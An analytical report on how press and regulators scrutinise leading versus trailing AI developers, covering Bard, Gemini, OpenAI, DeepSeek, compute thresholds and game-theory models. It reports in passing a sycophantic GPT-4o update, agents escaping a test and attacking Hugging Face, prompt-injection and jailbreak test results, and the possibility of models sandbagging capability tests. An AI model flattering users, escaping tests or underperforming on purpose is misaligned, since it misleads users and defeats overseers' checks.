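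Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, which became famous in 2022 when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. The public could try a limited version in an app that confined conversations to set scenarios. In December 2022, as ChatGPT spread quickly, Google's staff asked at a company meeting whether Google had missed its chance. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, answered that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival*. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that he and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of "reputational risk". According to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, they feared that a chatbot's mistakes would make people doubt Google's other products.

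This is unusually direct evidence that fear of a reputational penalty slowed a developer down. But executives whose company has fallen behind have a reason to call the delay prudent, and Google also had commercial reasons to wait. It earns money when people click on ads beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for ads. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* gives that reason alongside reputation. Gaurav Nemade, a former manager of LaMDA, told TheWrap that Google thought a lot about what might damage its name. Pichai gave a similar account in 2025. He said the chatbot still had many problems and was not yet at a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product" (NDTV, *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*). This implies that he expected people to be stricter with Google than with a start-up.

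It is unclear whether Google was technically behind in 2022. TheWrap called LaMDA more capable than ChatGPT, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post that OpenAI's underlying technology wasn't necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. But Fortune (2023) quotes the novelist Robin Sloan, who tested a writing assistant built by Google's researchers and found it of little use. Google certainly lacked a chatbot that the public could use freely.

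Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team until the company fired her over a paper criticising large language models, offered a simpler explanation. She told the Post that Google had been slow because it lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Under the rule that a developer cuts when *S > p × R*, the gain from speed (*S*) had been too small. ChatGPT made it larger, because Google might now lose its main business by waiting. The Post cites a New York Times report that Google declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. A spokesperson said that Google was still testing its AI for safety, and a proposal for shorter reviews doesn't prove that they got shorter. But Google's caution evidently depended on no rival winning over its users.

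### The Bard advertisement

In February 2023 Google announced Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, with a short clip on Twitter. In the clip, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile had taken the first one in 2004. Reuters reported the error, and on 8 February shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by 9%, a loss of $100 billion, according to Olson (2023), in *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*. Fortune (2023) puts the fall at 8%. The $100 billion loss was ten times the further investment that Microsoft was reportedly about to make in OpenAI.

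A misdated photograph can't by itself have caused Alphabet's $100 billion fall in value. South China Morning Post's *Google’s ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving* reports that Google held a launch event for its new search features on the same day, so investors may have been reacting to that too. They were also comparing Google with Microsoft, whose shares rose 3% when it announced that it would build ChatGPT into Bing and its office software, according to The Conversation. Microsoft was as famous as Google and had a worse record with chatbots, having shut down Tay within a day in 2016 because users had got it to praise Hitler. Its fame and past failures did not hurt its shares in 2023, probably because it had little search business to lose and a lot to gain. Alphabet's shares seem to have fallen more because investors expected Google to lose customers than because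 they thought it had tested Bard carelessly.

The following week, Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said Google had hesitated to announce a chatbot because of mistakes like this one, according to Fortune. Microsoft's demonstration of the new Bing had also contained errors. Google still opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March. The AI Incident Database describes the drop in the share price as temporary.

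### Gemini's images of people

Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024 and gave it an image generator. Users found that it drew historical figures as the wrong race, including Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform, and critics such as Elon Musk called Google "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). On 22 February, Google paused the generation of images of people.

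Alphabet's shares fell 4.5% to $138.75 when trading resumed after the weekend, erasing about $70 billion of its market value, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports a loss of 5.4%, or $96.9 billion, since the pause. Analysts were again thinking about search. Bloomberg News' *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings* cites Ben Reitzes of Melius Research, who warned that such problems could make people see Google as an unreliable source for AI and give its competitors an opening.

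Google had tried to stop its image generator from drawing mostly white people, and had overcorrected. Critics were therefore attacking a faulty safeguard, and a company that wanted to avoid similar criticism could either test its safeguards better or have fewer of them. Google did not rush to restore the feature. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that it would return in a couple of weeks, but Google brought back images of people only at the end of August, at first for paying subscribers.

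The AI Incident Database holds 35 reports on the Gemini images and 14 on the Bard advertisement. Judging by these counts, which measure coverage only roughly, Google seems to have got no easier treatment once chatbots were familiar and known to make mistakes. Google itself had become less timid. Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search* reports that Liz Reid, who runs the search business, told staff that occasional problems would not stop the company from adding AI features.

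### How long OpenAI's easy treatment lasted

TheWrap predicted in December 2022 that ChatGPT would attract more criticism as more people used it, including some that might otherwise have gone to Google. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and the tone of the news changed soon afterwards. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch. Coverage of AI rose tenfold, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. The study covers AI in general, so it doesn't show how much of the new worry was about OpenAI. By the end of March 2023, though, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data.

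Users stayed friendlier to ChatGPT than the press did, and the pressure on OpenAI came from journalists and officials. *ChatGPT: A Meta-Analysis after 2.5 Months* (2023) found that tweets about ChatGPT became less positive on average from January because more of them were neutral, while the share of negative tweets held steady. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) covered 314,645 tweets over a longer period and found that the share of positive tweets rose from 35.8% in December to 38.0% in June. The two results conflict on the trend, perhaps because the samples and software were different, but neither shows users turning against ChatGPT.

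By 2025 OpenAI was getting the kind of treatment Meta had received over Galactica. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its other tests and a user trial had gone well, and it had no specific test for flattery. Users could see this fault in every conversation, which helps explain why OpenAI acted within days.

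More serious accusations came later. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It introduced parental controls in September. Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. ChatGPT also accounts for most of the more recent self-harm cases in Atherton's list, though this may be because it has so many users.

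The Raine suit also accuses OpenAI of safety cutting in the strict sense. The parents allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 so that it could launch before a Google event. The Washington Post had reported the one-week schedule in July 2024, citing employees, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o. The allegation became much more threatening a year later, when lawyers could connect it to a death. Even the most closely watched developer may therefore face few consequences for shortening a test until somebody can point to a victim.

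### Fame and record against technical lead

Critics were easier on OpenAI in late 2022 than on Google in 2023, which is the opposite of what would happen if they were hardest on the company with the best chatbot. Other explanations fit better, though not equally well.

| Episode | Famous company with past controversies? | Users of the product at the time | Clear technical lead? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
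| Galactica, November 2022 | yes | few (a three-day demo) | only on some scientific tests | harsh |
| ChatGPT, first weeks | no | 1 million in five days | disputed | mostly warm |
| Bard advertisement, February 2023 | yes | almost none | no | harsh |
| Gemini images, February 2024 | yes | unclear (feature a few weeks old) | no | harsh |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | yes | hundreds of millions | no | harsh |

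Fame and past record match the response in every row, but technical lead does not. In April 2025, for example, GPT-4o was not even OpenAI's most capable model. The number of people using a product can't explain the reaction to Galactica or Bard, which hardly anyone had used, but the number using the company's other products can. Billions of people relied on Google's search engine or had accounts with Meta, so both companies had a reputation to lose before either had a successful chatbot.

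These five episodes can't show whether fame or record matters more, because there are so few of them and the two always appear together. The table also includes only episodes that became famous. If an obscure developer had released a worse model than Galactica in November 2022, few people would have noticed, and it wouldn't be in the table. That bias probably makes fame look like a better guide to how harshly critics judge a given fault than it is, but it also illustrates the advantage of being unknown.

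The claim that trailing developers escape scrutiny therefore fails for a large company that is catching up, as Google was in 2023, but it fits a newcomer better. OpenAI was the less-watched company when it launched ChatGPT, and it lost that advantage within about four months because ChatGPT grew so fast. A small developer whose model never becomes popular could keep the advantage for years.

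## Do regulators look harder at the leaders?

Regulators can demand documents from a company that no newspaper has written about, so they could make up for gaps in press coverage. But most of their public actions against AI developers since 2023 have followed a press report, a data leak or a complaint.

The table covers three regulators and leaves out the investigations of xAI's Grok. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The European Commission enforces the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose models.

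| Regulator and date | Target | Trigger | Time from launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garante, February 2023 | Replika, a companion chatbot from the small US firm Luka | Press reports and the Garante's own tests, which raised fears for children | about 5 years | Block on data processing; €5 million fine in 2025 |
| Garante, March 2023 | ChatGPT | Leak of users' data | 4 months | Block for about a month; €15 million fine in 2024, which a court annulled in 2026 |
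| FTC, July 2023 | OpenAI | Followed the same leak and a campaign group's complaint | 7 months | No public finding |
| Garante, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Sudden popularity and a consumer group's complaint | 10 days after R1's release | Block on data processing |
| FTC, September 2025 | Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI | Reports that companion chatbots had harmed teenagers | up to about 3 years | A study of the industry, not a prosecution |
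| FTC, summer 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies | Not public | over 3 years | Subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Garante, July 2026 | Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters | The Garante's own initiative | almost 4 years (to the fine) | €158,000 fine |
| European Commission, August 2026 | More than 30 developers | New legal powers | varies | Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November |

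### Size, complaints or nationality?

Size doesn't explain which AI services Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has targeted. Only one of the four, ChatGPT, led the market, and the Garante blocked Replika eight weeks before it blocked ChatGPT. It also acted against Character.AI without waiting for a complaint, according to Borsa Italiana's *AI: sanzione Garante Privacy per Character.AI* (2026).

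Fame may explain how quickly the Garante acts. It acted against DeepSeek within days and against ChatGPT within months, but took years to act against Replika. Few regulators worried about chatbots when Replika came out in 2017, so Character.AI is a fairer comparison. Character.AI opened to the public two months before ChatGPT and was fined almost four years after opening, while ChatGPT's fine came after two years. Acting against a famous target also brings a regulator publicity. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, wrote that the ChatGPT order was a success if the aim was to create a buzz, but was rushed and thinly reasoned.

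A Rome court later annulled OpenAI's fine, which suggests that large companies have an advantage over small ones. The Garante had alleged four violations, which Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* lists as failing to report the leak within 72 hours, training on personal data without a valid legal basis, telling users too little and not checking their ages. OpenAI had fixed some of these problems during the month-long block, but the Garante still fined the company and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television and the internet, according to TuttoTech's *Il Tribunale di Roma ha annullato la multa da 15 milioni* (2026).

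A court in Rome annulled the penalty in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken most of these rules. Diritto.it's *OpenAI, annullata la sanzione del Garante privacy* explains the court's reasoning. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, so the case already belonged in Ireland when the Garante adopted its decision that November.

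A company with no EU office can't use this rule, so any national privacy regulator may pursue it. Luka and DeepSeek were in that position. Privacy law therefore leaves a small foreign developer more exposed than OpenAI, regardless of press coverage. A fine may still be hard to collect, and DeepSeek told the Garante that European law didn't apply to it.

The FTC has concentrated on better-known companies. In 2023 it investigated OpenAI alone. Its 2025 study covered seven companies with chatbots popular among young people, and even the smallest AI company among them, Character Technologies, had about 20 million monthly users. The study left out Luka, which Italy had fined only months before. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, notes that an earlier FTC inquiry, into deals between AI developers and cloud companies, also centred on OpenAI and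 Anthropic.

The FTC's latest investigation began in the summer of 2026, as CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* relays a Reuters report that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents (models acting on their own over many steps) had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FTC also planned to examine METR, which tests leading developers' models.

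The incidents influenced what the FTC asked for. Its October subpoenas sought marketing material and documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Other AI companies were to receive demands later. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

### Brussels asks the quiet companies too

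The European Commission sent two sets of requests in August 2026 and used different criteria to choose who received each. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that one set asked roughly ten companies with the most advanced models about safety, and the other asked roughly twenty companies about copyright and training data (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

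The safety requests therefore went to the leaders in capability. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Commission's AI Office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. (Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but that is probably the total for both groups.) Keeping quiet therefore doesn't protect a company, and can be the reason it receives a request. This approach works only where the law requires every company to publish the same document, because a regulator can then check which companies haven't.

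The Commission's follow-up on 6 November was narrower, with further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. Virkkunen said that other companies had had incidents too, and that the Commission had sometimes learned of them from the press, although developers must report them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Google had confirmed breaches of its own in September. The other companies' incidents may have been less serious, or OpenAI and Anthropic may have drawn more questions because they had disclosed more. In the second case, the Commission is giving developers a reason to disclose less.

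Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

The Commission can also reach obscure developers indirectly. When an EU ban on "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about the apps' availability on their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Few people could name the makers of such apps, but most makers need an app store or a search engine to find customers. This approach works less well for an open-weight model, which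 people can copy from one site to another.

Across the whole record, complaints and publicised harm explain the choice of targets better than size or nationality. They preceded five of the eight actions in the table, including those against Replika and DeepSeek. OpenAI also appears in five, but ChatGPT has so many users that we would expect more complaints about it. Nationality explains little, since Italy brought privacy cases against both American and Chinese firms, and every company the FTC is known to have targeted is American. Relying on complaints is a weakness because somebody has to notice the harm first, and users can't tell when a developer has skipped a test.

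### How the laws decide who is covered

Laws aimed at the most dangerous models don't wait for complaints. They set thresholds in advance and exempt everyone below them. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For language models a rough formula is

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on.

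The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

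Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance* reported in 2025 that a draft of the Commission's guidelines called compute "an imperfect proxy" but the best available for legal certainty. The draft set the lower threshold at 10²² operations. The final version raised it, which matters for small developers. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, like the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models, takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations to train, so the draft would have covered it, but the final version does not.

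California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, has heavier duties. These include publishing a frontier safety framework (a policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them). New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with revenue.

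The next table compares models from five developers that trail OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in capability or users with the compute thresholds. The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, come from applying the formula to their published numbers. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is based, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta published its own figure, and the research institute Epoch AI estimated the other two.

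| Model | Training compute | EU general duties (10²³) | EU systemic-risk duties (10²⁵) | US state compute line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | inside | outside | outside |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | inside | outside | outside |
| Mistral Large 2 (2024) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | inside | inside | outside |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | inside | inside | outside |
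| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | inside | inside | inside |

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors may have crossed more thresholds. Still, R1, which upset the industry's ranking in January 2025, used only a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about a thirtieth of the American threshold. The AI Act also exempts developers of openly licensed models below the systemic-risk threshold from most documentation duties. R1's developer could therefore have met its main EU obligations with a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, without testing for dangerous uses.

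The Commission can partly close this gap by designating a model as a systemic risk even when its compute falls below the threshold. The criteria include the model's capabilities and its number of users. But officials have to notice a model before they can decide to designate it, and an automatic threshold was supposed to avoid relying on that.

### What a revenue threshold misses

Adding a revenue threshold makes sense if revenue indicates how much paperwork a company can afford, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would have to report critical incidents in California but would not have to publish a safety framework. A developer that gives its models away could also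 have millions of users and little revenue.

The threshold also lags behind fast-growing companies because it depends on the previous year's revenue. OpenAI, for example, earned far less than $500 million in 2022, and Epoch AI puts the compute behind GPT-4, its strongest model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If SB 53 had existed in 2023, it would have exempted OpenAI on both revenue and compute, despite ChatGPT's popularity.

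The rule on affiliates extends coverage to trailing products that belong to rich groups. Grok's revenue was modest in 2025, but xAI had merged with the social network X that March, and X's revenue was well above $500 million. An independent developer with an equally capable model may not be covered.

Compute thresholds have a similar weakness with modified models. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new developer only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so almost nobody who does it will come near the threshold.

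### The case for exempting small firms

The main argument for exemptions is that compliance costs are largely fixed. If writing a safety framework, running the tests it calls for and paying an outside auditor costs $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 40% for one that earns $5 million. The rule could drive out the small company and leave the leaders with less competition, even though a weak model with few users probably does little harm.

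Fines can be just as uneven. Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failures in safety precautions, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For any company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a flat €15 million. For one with €20 million in turnover, that is three-quarters of its annual revenue. Regulators needn't impose the maximum, but a small company's investors will take that risk into account.

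Large companies make this case as well as small developers. In July 2025, more than 45 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act by two years (The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025)). The Commission refused, though it planned to ease some reporting duties for smaller firms.

Exemptions also let a regulator with few specialists concentrate on the models most likely to be dangerous, though even that is difficult. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its powerful model Mythos but still had no access to it, while OpenAI had offered access to a new cybersecurity model unprompted. If officials struggle to examine two leading companies, having to examine a hundred small ones as well might lead them to examine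 all of them badly.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made the opposing argument when he vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. His objection is strongest for biology and cybersecurity, where one capable model in the wrong hands could do great damage even if its developer has few customers.

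A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger better than one based on compute. A short, cheap set of tests could show whether a small developer's model was close to a dangerous capability, and only developers whose models were close would have to do the expensive work. But someone has to run the tests before anyone knows which rules apply, and a developer could train a model to do badly on them. Lawmakers keep using compute because it is easier to measure.

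### Why governments banned DeepSeek

None of the laws above exempts foreign developers as such. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese firms had received some of the August requests, though she did not say whether these concerned safety or copyright. But the best-known government actions against a foreign developer, the restrictions on DeepSeek in 2025, were based on older laws and different concerns.

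Some regulators acted against DeepSeek over privacy. Italy blocked the company from processing Italians' data because it found that DeepSeek had given inadequate answers about what data it collected and where it was kept. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended from February to April 2025 and found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google over its transfers of data to China.

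Others were about national security. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government devices within two weeks of R1's breakthrough, and several American states did the same. Officials feared that the Chinese government could obtain whatever public employees typed into the app.

None of these restrictions was based on whether DeepSeek's models would help someone make a weapon or write malicious software. Italy's competition authority came closest to examining the model's behaviour in June 2025, when it opened an inquiry because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings.

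The grounds for a restriction matter because a penalty encourages safety work only if the work can reduce it. DeepSeek could satisfy a privacy regulator by changing how it handles data, but it could do little about a ban that rested on its being Chinese. Thorough safety testing would not have got its app back onto Australian government phones. A ban that applies whether or not the developer cuts safety work is not part of the reputational penalty, *R*, in the earlier rule. It may weaken the incentive to do safety work, since the company has fewer customers left to lose in that country.

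The bans also applied only to the app, not the model. Anyone could still download R1 and run it on their own machines, which kept their data out of China but left the model's weaknesses in place. Microsoft was selling access to R1 through its cloud service by the end of January 2025.

### The American tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, eight months after the first bans. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

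Two of the tests concerned safety directly. In one, CAISI gave an AI agent an ordinary task and hid malicious instructions in the material it had to read. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents built on the American models, and in simulations they sent fraudulent emails and downloaded malicious software. The other test used a common "jailbreak", a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. The updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

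CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek's strongest model, V3.1.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be chance, but CAISI was not a neutral party. The government had asked it to assess Chinese models as part of a plan for American dominance in AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. Three of the four American models were closed, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can add protections that an open-weight developer cannot enforce. The results are good evidence that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse, but weaker evidence that DeepSeek had skipped tests, since a developer can run a test, see a bad result and release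 the model anyway.

The evaluation is also evidence that foreign developers do not escape examination. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models after their release, without needing the company's consent, and published an unflattering comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have agreements for CAISI to test their models before release, which gives them a chance to fix problems before the public hears of them.

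### What China requires at home

China's rules for public chatbots have no threshold for compute or revenue. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Even a small Chinese start-up must therefore clear such a chatbot with officials before launch. SB 53 places no comparable duty on a Californian start-up of the same size.

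The accompanying technical standard sets unusually specific requirements. A developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. To stop developers from passing by making a model refuse everything, the standard also requires at least 500 harmless questions, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

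Most of those 31 risks concern what a chatbot says. The first group covers threats to the state and to "core socialist values", and others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of people's rights. A developer could pass with a model that is good at helping hackers, as long as their questions did not resemble those in the test. CAISI's results for DeepSeek are consistent with this, because the company had a registered chatbot in China and a model that failed badly against a simple jailbreak.

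The measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a service that a Chinese company offers only abroad, or what foreigners do with an open-weight model after downloading it. So Chinese rules give foreign users of DeepSeek's models little protection. The bans in those users' own countries did not require any safety tests either.

### Who signed the White House accord

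The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump announced the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a one-page agreement. It asks developers of frontier models to set up internal controls on dangerous capabilities and a team to check those controls, appoint an independent outside auditor, and form a board committee to oversee all of it.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Microsoft, Amazon, the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir had executives at the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It matters little that AMD and Palantir did not sign, because neither competes to build the most capable models. Microsoft and Amazon both develop their own models and sell other companies' models to businesses.

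The accord's signatories include Meta and xAI, which trail in capability. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. But all six signatories are large American companies. Mistral, DeepSeek and the small start-ups did not sign, so a reporter who finds one of them without an outside auditor can't accuse it of breaking its word. The signatories themselves risk little more than that accusation, because the accord has no penalties or deadline.

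A separate scheme for voluntary federal reviews of advanced models could widen the gap. The White House planned to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on how the reviews would work, but would not say whether it would publish the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

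## When does scrutiny change what a developer does?

The White House accord carries no penalties, so it restrains its signatories only if they fear the publicity from breaking a promise. In 2025 a group of academics built two mathematical models of that kind of fear. Both use evolutionary game theory, which follows populations whose members copy whatever behaviour is earning more at the moment, without regard to conscience or long-term plans. The share of careful developers therefore grows or shrinks depending on whether care earns more than carelessness.

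### Two models of the press as a regulator

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, March 2025) models a game with four players in each round: a developer, a user, a regulator and a commentator, who stands for journalists and other opinion leaders. The developer chooses whether to pay extra to make its product safe. The user either follows the commentator's advice or never adopts AI. The commentator can pay to investigate the developer and get the answer right, or guess at no cost. The regulator can pay to supervise properly and fine unsafe developers, or do nothing.

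In the main examples, adoption is worth 4 to the developer, safety costs 0.5 and the commentator's guesses are wrong half the time. If the commentator investigates and the user listens, a safe developer earns 3.5 and an unsafe one earns nothing. If the commentator guesses and the regulator does nothing, a safe developer earns 1.5 on average and an unsafe one earns 2, so unsafe development spreads. An active regulator with a fine of 1.5 reduces the unsafe developer's average to 1.25, which is less than the safe developer earns.

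The result therefore depends on whether investigating pays for the commentator. Let *b* be the reputation a commentator gains from correct advice, *w* the reputation lost through wrong advice, *e* the chance that a guess is wrong and *i* the cost of investigating. If every user follows the advice, commentators investigate when

*e × (b + w) > i*.

With *e* = 0.5 and *w* = 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile if being right brings any credit. One that costs 5 is worthwhile only if the credit exceeds 9. When investigating is worthwhile, developers stay safe and regulators have no reason to spend money on supervision. In another version of the model, commentators investigate regulators instead. Developers then behave only if regulators do their job, and supervision can break down if it is very expensive.

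Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, play all four roles. The simulated developers mostly chose safety when commentators investigated developers, but did so less reliably when commentators investigated regulators. These results show how chatbots respond to a list of payoffs, so they are weak evidence about companies.

The September model removes the regulator and makes the press fallible. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, give users four options. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, follow a good news outlet that charges for its work, or follow a free one whose advice is no better than a coin toss. Subtracting an unsafe developer's payoff from a safe one's gives the condition under which safety pays:

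*x × (2q − 1) × b > c*.

Here *x* is the share of users who follow the good outlet, *q* is the chance that the outlet is right, *b* is now what adoption is worth to the developer and *c* is the cost of safety. In one of the paper's examples, *q* is 0.9, *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1, so the developer gains from safety once more than 31% of users follow the good outlet. If the outlet were right only 60% of the time, the developer would lose from safety even if every user followed the outlet.

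Whether users pay for news depends on how many developers are safe. In the same example, users gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 to read the good outlet. Once about 88% of developers are safe, users do better to stop paying for news and adopt every product. Careless developers then return, the news becomes worth paying for again and the cycle restarts. If fewer than about 30% of developers are safe, users do better to avoid AI altogether than to pay for news, so no readers are left to reward a developer for improving.

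Correia da Fonseca and colleagues ran their equations from 1,172,286 starting points, and in 38.6% of them the population ended with only unsafe developers and no users. In simulations of 100 users and 50 developers, where players occasionally tried something at random, the population could escape that state. The press therefore has real power in the model, but less of it whenever things seem to be going well.

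### What the models leave out

Neither model lets coverage differ between developers. In the March model, a commentator who investigates learns the truth about any developer, and in the September model, *q* is the same for all of them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues propose adding biased outlets, which might start out trusting or distrusting every developer, but that wouldn't represent a newspaper that investigates OpenAI and ignores a start-up.

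Adding one variable does. Let *k* be the chance that the good outlet covers a particular developer at all, and assume that users who hear nothing about a developer decide without regard to its safety. Safety then pays when

*k × x × (2q − 1) × b > c*.

With the same numbers, *k* must exceed 31% for a developer to be careful if every user follows the good outlet, and 62.5% if only half do. A developer that the outlet covers 80% of the time would be careful in both cases, and one covered 20% of the time would be careful in neither. This is another form of the earlier rule, *S > p × R*, since *k* and *q* determine the chance of exposure and the number of attentive users determines the penalty.

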